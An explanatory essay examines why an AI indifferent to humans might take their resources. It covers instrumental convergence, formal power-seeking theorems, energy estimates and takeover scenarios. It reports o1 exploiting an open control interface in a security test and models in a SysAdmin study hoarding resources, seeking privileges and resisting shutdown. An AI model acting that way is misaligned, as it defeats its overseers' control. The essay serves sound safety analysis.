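# Why an AI without malice might harm people instead of ignoring them

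## The objection that AI would ignore us, and the standard reply

Some researchers warn that a machine far more capable than people could cause human extinction. People new to this warning often ask why such a machine would bother. It would have no grudge, and humans mostly leave ants alone despite being much cleverer than them. The standard reply is that an AI could kill people without wanting them dead, by putting the matter, energy and land they depend on to some other use. Three writers gave the reply its present form between about 2007 and 2014: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California; the computer scientist Steve Omohundro; and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford.

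A *superintelligence* is an AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including engineering and persuasion, much as the chess program Stockfish does in chess. *Malice* is a wish to harm someone for its own sake, like that of an arsonist who burns down a house because he hates its owner. *Indifference* means having no preference about what happens to people, as most drivers have none about the midges that die on the windshield. *Slight care* is a real but very weak preference for human survival. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as a person may want to hear a piece of music. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which people do only to stay out of trouble.

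### Four versions of the objection

The newcomer's question runs several claims together, and an answer to one of them may leave the others standing.

Some critics argue that an AI would have no motive to harm us. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, added that an "evil" AI would need traits such as vengeance and bellicosity, which no programmer would bother to put in. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes both men and replies that no serious expert fears an evil machine. A bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward can wreck a city without having any feelings. Bostrom agrees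 with Pinker that intelligence and final goals vary independently, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers from this that an intelligent machine need not be hostile, while Bostrom infers that it need not be kind. Both inferences are sound, and together they leave open the possibility that an AI would be indifferent to us.

Some claim instead that we are too insignificant for a superintelligence to notice. World of Weird Things' *When machines won't need us anymore* (2025) imagines a machine that bears people no ill will, thinks about them as little as we think about ants, and withdraws to pursue its own projects. Singularity Weblog's *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You* suggests that an AI might regard humanity as we regard *Australopithecus africanus*, a distant ancestor that does not concern us today.

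Another argument is that the universe holds plenty of resources elsewhere. The entrepreneur Zeljko Svedic made this case in a blog post called *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*. He argued that most conflicts between species come from competition over resources, and that a superintelligence would not need what we need. Polar cold is good for cooling, vacuum for making electronics, and strong, constant sunlight for solar panels, so deserts, ocean depths and deep space would suit a superintelligence well.

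Svedic also held the boldest version, that the AI would leave Earth, since a journey of several centuries to a nearby star is no hardship for something that lives forever. Anyone who predicts this has to explain why the AI would give up the Earth, and abundant resources elsewhere are not enough of a reason. A superintelligence could send machines to other stars while still using the Earth, which has the advantage of being where it already is.

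The Effective Altruism Forum post *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* offers one possible reason an AI might leave people alone. It uses evolutionary biology and game theory to examine how mutually powerful agents tend to coexist, and it predicts that a misaligned AGI (an artificial general intelligence whose goals diverge from those of its makers) would probably cooperate with people or purposely avoid them. But this prediction assumes that people are powerful too. An AI would avoid people on purpose only if they could still hurt it, so someone who defends the objection this way can't also claim that people are too insignificant for it to notice.

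### What the ants can prove

Both sides compare humans to ants. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Yudkowsky remarked that people who put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be are trying to build a skyscraper, not to kill the ants. Torres makes much the same comparison with a suburb, where the ants want underground colonies and the people want houses, and the people get their way because they have bulldozers. Newport quotes Yudkowsky's remark in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* and complains that he never explains how anyone will create a superintelligent machine. That complaint questions whether such a machine will be built, but it doesn't show that people would be safe if one were.

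The example of building a skyscraper over an ant heap is a good answer to the claim that AI would ignore us because we are insignificant. The ant heap's insignificance doesn't protect it. If anything, it removes the only reason the builder might have had to go around it.

The ant analogy is a much weaker argument for extinction. Another forum post, *Help me to understand AI alignment*, points out that we have not killed all the ants and have not even tried. Builders destroy thousands of colonies, but ants in general flourish. Taken at face value, the analogy implies that a superintelligence would kill a great many people but that humanity would survive. Whether we should trust that prediction at all depends on why ants do so well and whether the same causes would apply to us.

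Ants seem to survive alongside people mainly because people leave most land habitable, largely because they need it habitable themselves. Humans want forests, soil and breathable air, and ants benefit from these too. Machines don't need any of them. They could tolerate less oxygen or toxic rain, and if they built a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light, the Earth would freeze. An ant colony also needs only a patch of meadow, whereas billions of people depend on harvests, fuel and transport, so losing just the richest energy sources could starve a large part of humanity.

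People also have little use for anthills at present. We could cover every one with solar panels, but there are cheaper places to put panels and we don't need that many. Better technology and greater demand would change that, since an anthill's carbon and silicon are raw material to anyone who can process them easily. Skeptics answer that leaving a thing alone usually takes less energy than remaking it, and that a more advanced agent might extract what it needs more precisely and disturb less. I don't see how the analogy can settle this, because the answer depends on how much effort it would take to use the Earth and how much the Earth is worth compared with the rest of the solar system.

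People differ from ants in two further ways, one of which gives an AI more reason to harm us and the other of which offers some hope. First, ants cannot build a rival to humanity, but people who have built one superintelligence might build another. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?* and argues that taking people apart would probably be easier for the AI than protecting all its infrastructure from whatever they built next. Second, people design AIs, whereas ants did not design the human brain. If ants had been able to make us find them as lovable as puppies, they would have little to fear from us. This is the most hopeful difference, but it is a reason to expect that an AI might not be indifferent to us, not a reason to think that an indifferent one would be safe.

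### How the reply took shape

The best-known sentence in the debate comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..."

People nearly always quote Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms without its context. Just before it, the chapter describes an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made molecules from laboratories by mail, and uses them to bootstrap molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds with individual atoms. Yudkowsky guesses that all this might take a week. He writes that such an AI wouldn't need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. This would kill us unless the AI specifically considered the effects on living things when choosing what to do. The sentence about atoms comes next, and then Yudkowsky warns that the AI runs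 on a faster timescale than human thought. In context, the sentence applies to an AI with almost total power over matter, not to every AI that happens not to care about us.

The passage also more or less assumes the motive. Being able to use our atoms does not give an AI a reason to do so. Omohundro supplied the reason at about the same time. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues against the assumption that "AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless". In a March 2008 talk at the University of Memphis, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

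A robot whose goal is to play chess can't do so while switched off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. It would play less chess if its goal changed, so it will protect that goal. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, so it will try to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt in the process. Omohundro compared the outcome to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is vivid but a little unfortunate, because the example is meant to show a robot with no disorder, which has a harmless goal and reasons well about how to reach it.

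Omohundro later reduced the resource step to one conditional, in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. The argument is hard to fault in this form, but it doesn't cover goals that more resources don't help, and it ignores what must be given up to get the resources. Omohundro also defined a drive as a tendency that will be present *unless explicitly counteracted*. He was describing what careless designers should expect, and he thought careful designers could do better.

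Bostrom's 2012 paper generalized the idea. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests the kind of urge people feel, and an agent can pursue a goal without one, as people do when they pay their taxes.

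Bostrom also rejects an argument close to the newcomer's objection. The argument is that people accumulate wealth largely for status, so a superintelligence with no society to impress would stop at a modest level, perhaps enough computing power to run its own mind and a virtual world. Bostrom replies that with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere for computers and defenses. Self-copying probes would make distant resources easy to obtain, since the agent would need only one successful launch and the probes would then multiply on their own.

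This counts against the idea that a machine would seek few resources, but less against Svedic, who would be happy to see the probes go. On the Earth itself, Bostrom writes in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". He also describes an AI whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more decimals. Once it expected more decimals from destroying the species, its behaviour would change immediately, without any change in its goal. He acknowledges that other powerful agents would complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understands.

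Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the two theses with the claim that the first superintelligence might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. Yudkowsky's passage had assumed that an AI would have such power. Bostrom made this a separate premise, which a critic could accept or reject independently of the premise about motives.

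Yudkowsky himself answered Svedic using the example of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Svedic had said that the Earth is probably a poor place to make them. Yudkowsky replied that this does not matter, because the maximizer always prefers one more paperclip, and the Earth's material will make more of them however much of the universe it has already converted. He added that using the Earth must not put paperclips elsewhere at risk. In an exchange on the economics site Econlib (2016), he made the same point in economic terms, saying that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which the AI counts in paperclips. This seems to me a better statement than the one about atoms, because it identifies what the AI gives up by sparing us, which raises the question of how much that is.

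### The reply in public

In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a loose adaptation of Bostrom's book for lay readers, Scott Alexander argues mainly from the AI's need for computing power and hardly mentions atoms. He supposes that someone tells a superintelligence to find as many digits of pi as it can in a year. With its present hardware it can find a trillion. If it instead spent a month gaining control of TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, it could work two hundred times faster and find more than 180 trillion digits in the remaining eleven months. Controlling every computer would help more, and controlling civilization would help even more, since the AI could then direct people to build more computers. In this example, people lose control of the world before the AI has a use for their bodies, and they may even be useful to it for a while.

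AISafety.info, a volunteer project that answers common questions, comes closer to Yudkowsky. Its answer to *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* is that malevolence matters less than indifference, and it compares the danger to the mass death of insects through human activity. Another of its answers, *Why might we expect a superintelligence to be hostile by default?*, describes an AI whose only goal is to eradicate cancer and which kills everyone by releasing an engineered virus. This is a different argument, though readers easily confuse the two. The cancer AI kills people because their deaths fulfill its badly chosen goal, whereas the chess robot harms people through what it takes in pursuit of a goal that has nothing to do with them. A reply to the newcomer needs the chess robot example, because one can always hope to choose a better goal than the cancer AI's.

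The atoms sentence has become a kind of motto. The Reddit forum r/ControlProblem displays it in its introduction, and Soares builds *But why would the AI kill us?* around it, adding that the biosphere holds a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other. Yudkowsky repeated it on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless* in February 2023, when the hosts asked why an AI would hate us. He said the AI would care about something "which makes no mention of you", because its programmers did not know how to include us. He compared the prediction to expecting Stockfish to win at chess, which anyone can do without foreseeing its moves. If everyone were still alive, he argued, the superintelligence would prefer some other arrangement of their atoms. One host also asked why it could not treat us as we treat ants, ignoring them unless they get into the cereal. Yudkowsky's immediate answer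 was about how hard it is to pick a kind mind out of all the possible ones, and did not address the comparison with ants.

He and Soares returned to the objection in the fifth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which phrases it as "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" The chapter's online companion, *Its Favorite Things*, bases much of its case on two further claims, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Neither claim follows from the sentence about atoms. A reader could accept everything Omohundro and Bostrom say about resources and still think that people would have something to sell, or that a machine that had learned from people would care about them a little.

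## Why an indifferent agent would take what we need

The standard reply is easier to test as a list of premises, since most critics reject one or two of them and accept the rest. It runs roughly like this:

1. The AI has goals about the state of the world.
2. At least one of these goals is open-ended, meaning that more resources can always serve it a little better.
3. Matter, energy and space are among the resources that serve it.
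4. The places where people live hold such resources in usable form, and so do people's bodies.
5. Taking them yields more than it costs.
6. The AI is able to take them.
7. The AI is indifferent to what happens to people.

Therefore the AI takes them, and people die as a side effect.

None of the steps in the list involves malice. The AI's motive comes from its open-ended goal. But the step "takes them" is vague about how much the AI takes, and people can survive a small loss. Everyone dies only if the AI takes a great deal, or takes something everyone depends on, such as sunlight.

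### A formal version of the argument

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a small mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions consume resources and others produce them, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. The agent scores the final state of each region and always follows a plan with the highest possible total score.

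In symbols, if region 1 ends in state s₁, region 2 in state s₂, and so on, the total is

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Suppose people live in region h. The agent is indifferent to h if U_h is constant, so that h adds the same amount to the total whether it ends up as a city or bare rock.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan within one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. Let u be the highest total score the agent can reach outside h without resources from h. Theorem 2 applies to an indifferent agent with a cheap lunch available in h. If the resources gained would make possible some plan b elsewhere that scores more than u, then every optimal plan takes resources from h. This follows because region h contributes the same constant c whatever happens there, so carrying out the cheap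 lunch and following b scores U(b) + c, while a plan that takes nothing from h scores at most u + c.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about h. Let Δ be the gap between the scores it gives to the best and worst possible states of h. If U(b) is greater than u + Δ, every optimal plan still takes resources from h. So caring about a region protects it only if the agent values the region's state at least as much as what it could gain by using the region's resources.

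Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that these results will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The results are still useful because they separate the argument's conclusion from its assumptions. The numbered premises reappear as assumptions of the theorem: there are resources to be had, the agent can get them, getting them yields at least as much as it uses, and there is something left to improve elsewhere. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the theorems show only that the agent takes something from h. Finding out how much requires a more specific model.

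### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares provide such a model, which they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent wants 1s, and it gives each region a weight that determines how much a 1 there is worth. If the weight is zero, the agent is indifferent to that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region h, and the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as h has cells, the agent burns every cell in h or all but one.

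These numbers are invented for illustration and are not from the paper. Region a starts as 0000 and has weight 1. The human region h starts as 1010 and has weight w. The agent has four plans worth comparing.

| Plan | Region a ends as | Region h ends as | Score | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.75 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave h alone | XX11 | 1010 | 2 + 2w | 2 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Burn all of h | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
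| Burn only the 0s in h | X111 | 1X1X | 3 + 2w | 3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Rewrite h | XXX1 | 1111 | 1 + 4w | 1 | 1.4 | 4 | 9 |

If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two cells of region a to fix the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns h, it gets enough energy to fix all four cells of a, and it scores 4. Giving h a weight of 0.1 doesn't change the choice, since stripping h still scores 4 and leaving it alone scores 2.2. Theorem 3 applies here because h can hold from zero to four 1s, so Δ is 0.4, and 4 is more than 2 + 0.4. At weight 2, the agent instead burns most of region a to turn h into 1111, which scores 9, against 6 for leaving h alone. Leaving h alone isn't the best plan at any weight, because burning its two 0s always adds a point.

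If people want their region to stay 1010, they lose that arrangement either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude that their agent interferes with h whatever its weights are. But this is partly because the agent counts 1s. An agent that scored h by its closeness to 1010, and gave that score enough weight, would leave h as it was. So the right-hand column, like the cancer AI example, illustrates a badly chosen goal, and only the w = 0 column illustrates indifference.

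Now suppose that region a starts as 1111 and h has weight 0. The agent already has the highest score it can get, so burning h adds nothing, and the agent has no reason either to strip h or to spare it. The danger from an indifferent agent therefore depends on whether it can still improve its score.

The model also leaves out a lot. Its agent finds the best plan without effort, while any real system has to approximate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede this, but they expect a powerful enough approximation to strip the region too if it could work out how. The Bit Universe has no rival agents, and nobody in it fights back. The score depends only on how things end up, so the agent can't have a goal about its own conduct, such as never killing anyone or never using more energy than a task needs. A sensible designer would try rules of this kind first.

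The philosopher David Thorstad presses this last point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He asks why a superintelligence clever enough to defeat humanity would decide so crudely, when it could have, for example, a bounded utility function or fixed moral constraints. He also asks why the designers, who presumably set the weights, would give the human region a low one. Yet he accepts the result for an agent that really is indifferent, and compares its indifference to his own attitude toward coffee beans, which he grinds to powder every morning. He objects that we already knew this, and that the theorems don't show whether such an agent is likely to exist.

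### Whether goals would be open-ended

An AI may keep acquiring resources even if its goal is one it can finish. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be perfectly certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification, so it can use more resources to check repeatedly. The benefit shrinks with each check but never quite reaches zero. If checking has no downside that the AI cares about, it keeps checking and acquiring resources to do so. Making the AI care less about the distant future doesn't help much either, because it would also care less about downsides that arise then. Sending out one more probe in a hundred million years can still be worth it.

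Suppose the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that it has its 32 paperclips. All further checking can then be worth at most a thousandth of the value of the goal. If the AI is completely indifferent to people and taking what we need has no downside for it, that is enough reason to do so to keep checking. But a small downside, a small risk of retaliation or a very slight care for people would outweigh it. A bounded goal therefore makes an indifferent AI much easier to make safe, though it isn't enough on its own.

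Yudkowsky thinks that AI development will favor systems that don't stop. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 post on the website of his institute, MIRI, he begins by arguing that companies can always make a little more profit from a system that does a little more. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count this as a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, its competitors would carry on.

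Yudkowsky's other argument is that developers train systems by rewarding them for solving hard problems, which takes persistence. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which in a 2024 security test had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program had failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model searched the network, found a control interface that someone had left open, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn although it has no feelings about pawns. Someone could build a version that lets its opponent have a pawn or two when it is sure to win, but that version wouldn't be any simpler.

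These examples give his argument less support than it needs. o1 kept looking for a way to get the text, but its goal was finite, and getting the text completed it. Stockfish competes for every pawn but has no goal once the game is over. Training on hard problems clearly favors systems that don't give up before the task is done, but it's much less clear that it favors systems that want more afterwards. The commercial argument is stronger here because a company always has another task to assign. But the open-ended goal is then the company's, and it's unclear whether the AI would acquire one too.

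Yudkowsky offers two more technical reasons to think that it might. One is that a lazy agent may not stay lazy. The economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that *satisfice*, meaning that they accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. But building a tireless successor to do the work may well be good enough, and may even be the laziest choice available. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had raised the same worry in their paper. The argument shows only that satisficing permits a dangerous plan. An agent with a simpler way to finish its task might never consider building a successor.

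The other reason is that a goal covering the whole world is simpler to specify than one with limits on space, time and effort. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, Yudkowsky expects at least one of them to be unlimited. Once the rest are satisfied, that one is enough to give the AI a use for more energy. This seems to be his best argument, because it doesn't require the AI to resemble a paperclip maximizer. But the same reasoning suggests that one of the hundred wants might favor people.

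Some experimental evidence suggests that training can turn a means into an end. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that this carries over to language models, which have read much of what people have written and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He is probably right about that mistake, but a model could explain why a goal is silly and still have it.

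### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

Some philosophers dispute an earlier step, the inference that an AI will seek resources because they would help it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because trying would require giving up too much and would probably fail. For some goals, pursuing resources wastes time. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it stopped to build better technology.

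Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two options, such as calculating more digits of pi or repurposing humanity's atoms, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Some biases do appear when there are more options or a series of choices. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that give it more choices later and, in many cases, towards keeping its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

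The bias towards later choices can lead an agent to take risks instead of staying safe. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably pull the trigger. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow added that plans to seek power are more numerous but also less predictable, so that two of the biases pull in opposite directions, and that it is hard to know which is stronger.

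*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives more support to the idea that they will. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, and with what probability. If one option gives the agent everything another gives and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to widening the range this much, because they help with nearly any goal.

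The two results are compatible. Gallow lets the agent care about which act it performs, so it might dislike interrupting its calculations even if the interruption would pay off. Tarsney's agent cares only about the final outcome, so extra possibilities can't hurt it. The Bit Universe also leaves out preferences about how the outcome is reached, and this omission may be the crux. An AI has a standing reason to gather resources if it cares only about results, but it may not if it also cares how it achieves them. Tarsney adds that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and that no measure of power can rank all of these choices without some knowledge of the agent's goals. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind from the start.

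Gallow's work counts against the claim that almost any possible AI would take our resources. The numbered argument doesn't make that claim, because it assumes an AI with an open-ended goal about the world. But given Gallow's work, one can't establish that assumption by pointing to the vast number of possible minds, and has to show instead that the ways people actually build AI tend to produce such goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by deriving an AI's incentive to escape human override without assuming anything about how possible goals are distributed. It concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its strength, isn't enough to make a prediction.

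Thorstad makes a related point about degree. He has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and he asks why an AI would pursue power to the point of ruining humanity. The example is a little awkward, because he says he wouldn't rob a bank because he values fairness, the law and the welfare of others, and an indifferent AI wouldn't care about anyone's welfare. Still, although agents commonly want some resources, the claim that an AI would want them without limit needs its own argument.

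### Resource-seeking in current models

The best evidence would come from watching what AI systems do when they could take more than they need. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models run a Linux computer, with 2,800 tasks in all. The models could finish the tasks honestly, but extra access or control would have helped. An AI judge then looked for power-seeking, such as hoarding resources, gaining unneeded privileges and resisting shutdown.

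The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. Before this correction, resource acquisition alone averaged 0.87 percent. After it, the rate for all kinds of power-seeking ranged from zero to between 5 and 6 percent, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it was confused by seeing the names of later tasks and started on them before being asked. The judge could detect power-seeking, since it caught every case when the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power. But it was lenient about unneeded administrator commands, which the researchers had tuned it to ignore where they are standard practice.

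The study also bears on Yudkowsky's claim about persistence. Power-seeking appeared in 8.7 percent of the tasks on which a model spent 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1 percent of those that took five turns or fewer. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, never finished more than 43 percent of its tasks, and showed no power-seeking. It is roughly the easygoing AI that Yudkowsky says no company would settle for. But Claude Opus 4.6 finished 75 to 81 percent of its tasks with a power-seeking rate of about 1 percent, so at least at this level of ability, a model can be persistent and useful while rarely seeking power.

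These numbers are reassuring about the models that Azarm and colleagues tested, which newer ones have since overtaken, but they are weaker evidence about the argument. Each task allowed at most 25 turns and had a definite end, so a model with an open-ended goal would have had little time to act on it and little to gain. The researchers suggest tests that run for days or weeks, long enough for small gains in control to add up.

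## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity

The physicist Frank Tipler, in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), argues that resources elsewhere are too plentiful for an AI to bother with ours. People can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AIs could live almost anywhere. He expects them to leave the Earth "and never look back". He compares this to our ancestors leaving the East African Rift Valley and asks whether anyone wants to return.

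But as with Svedic's prediction, an AI could go elsewhere and still use the Earth, just as millions of people still live in the Rift Valley. Tipler suggests in passing that AIs might take the Moon and Mars apart. If those are worth dismantling, abundance elsewhere can't protect the Earth. He also expects AIs to share scientists' non-violent outlook, but that is a claim about their values, and it would be just as reassuring if the universe were small.

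*But why would the AI kill us?* by Soares argues that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so it would take our resources if they yield more than it uses up in collecting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of this for their model. The comparison also has to count what the same machines could have gathered elsewhere. While machines are scarce, the AI might therefore send them to a rich asteroid first and leave the Earth for later, but the scarcity won't last long if the machines can build more machines.

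### Sunlight, bodies and forests

The Earth catches only a tiny share of the Sun's light. It blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, and by the time the light gets here it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun. The share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m / 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same fraction in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the percentage they print beside it is a hundred times too large. It should be 0.000000045 percent.

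In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky converts this fraction into money. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Even if he gave his fortune away at random in lots of $77, it would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and he could spend $77 on far more than 2.2 billion things. The book's supplement makes the same point with a pile of forty-one stones. You could keep one in your house at almost no expense, but you almost certainly don't.

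The comparison is a good answer to Tipler because it shows that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. It doesn't show that an AI would have no reason to spare humanity, and Yudkowsky says he meant it only as a reply to the argument from size.

Keeping people alive takes much less power than lighting the whole planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts. On Arnault's scale, that is less than a twentieth of a cent. Crops store only about one percent of the light that falls on them, so growing our food takes perhaps a hundred times as much, or a few cents. Yudkowsky uses the 800 gigawatts to argue against the argument from abundance, since an AI that wanted us alive could spare that much power even if the solar system were small.

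The sentence about atoms brings to mind the energy stored in living things. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. This is about right for land, where plants hold roughly 10⁸ joules per square metre, as much as sunlight delivers in six to ten days, depending on the climate. The table compares these amounts with present human energy use, about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, and with the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The two figures for stored energy are rough estimates, and the one for bodies assumes 500 million joules per person.

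| | Amount | Beside present human energy use | Beside the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 9,000 times as much | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| Power for eight billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 4 percent | 1 part in 480 trillion |
| Energy stored in land plants | 1.5 × 10²² J | 25 years' worth | 40 microseconds' worth |
| Energy stored in human bodies | 4 × 10¹⁸ J | 2 to 3 days' worth | 10 nanoseconds' worth |

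An AI that already runs on the Sun's full output would gain almost nothing by burning the forests, and even less by burning us. For an AI still confined to the Earth, with an industry about the size of ours, the forests would supply a quarter of a century of energy. Even that AI would probably want the ground more than the trees. A typical forest stores about three times as much energy per square metre as the average for all land, but a solar panel that converts a fifth of the light to electricity would collect that much about every three months.

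### How people would die

An AI could therefore kill everyone by running enough industry on Earth or taking enough of the sunlight, even if it didn't want the atoms in their bodies.

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. People now release about 19 trillion watts, which is tiny compared with the 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. An industry that released about 600 times as much heat as people do now would add the equivalent of a tenth of that sunlight. This would warm the planet by roughly six degrees Celsius, even before melting ice and moister air added to the warming. If the AI's energy use started at our present level and doubled every year, it would grow that large in a little over nine years.

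The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI might boil off the oceans to cool its computers. That would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, or more than six million years of present human energy use, so the heat would kill people long before the oceans were gone. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, called climate damage from rapid industrialization much more important than a Dyson sphere, and more plausible.

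A Dyson sphere would still be deadly. Soares expects the Earth to freeze behind one, but according to a note in the supplement, infrared radiation from the panels could cook it. The outcome depends on where the collectors send their waste heat. If they sat inside the Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in every direction, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now. But it would arrive as infrared, which crops can't use, so harvests would fail even if the temperature hardly changed.

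The solar system probably holds enough material for such a sphere, though another commenter under Soares's post doubts it. Mercury alone, spread over a sphere the size of its own orbit, would provide nearly eight kilograms per square metre, not much less than an ordinary solar panel weighs. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone could build the sphere, which is a harder question.

Leaving a gap for the Earth would also mean giving up more sunlight than Yudkowsky's $77 suggests. Because the Sun is a broad disc, a sphere at Mercury's distance would need a hole about 430,000 kilometres in radius to keep all of the Sun visible from the Earth. About one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would escape through the hole, and most of that would miss the Earth. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $2.3 million. More collectors further out could catch most of the stray light and bring that figure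 back down. According to the supplement, collectors closer to the Sun have to orbit faster than the Earth does, so the gap would drift out of line with us unless the AI kept it aligned. Sparing the Earth would still be a small sacrifice for an AI that can enclose a star, but it would have to be deliberate.

### What a delay would cost

For an AI with ambitions beyond the solar system, the greatest loss from sparing us may be time. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number still within reach at about four billion. If protecting the Earth slows the AI's first factories, its probes leave later and reach fewer galaxies.

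Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. He adds that people who expect AI to advance as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares do should expect a delay of hours or days. He estimates that the AI's total gain from killing everyone would be between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. For comparison, a trillionth of everything people now produce is about $100 a year.

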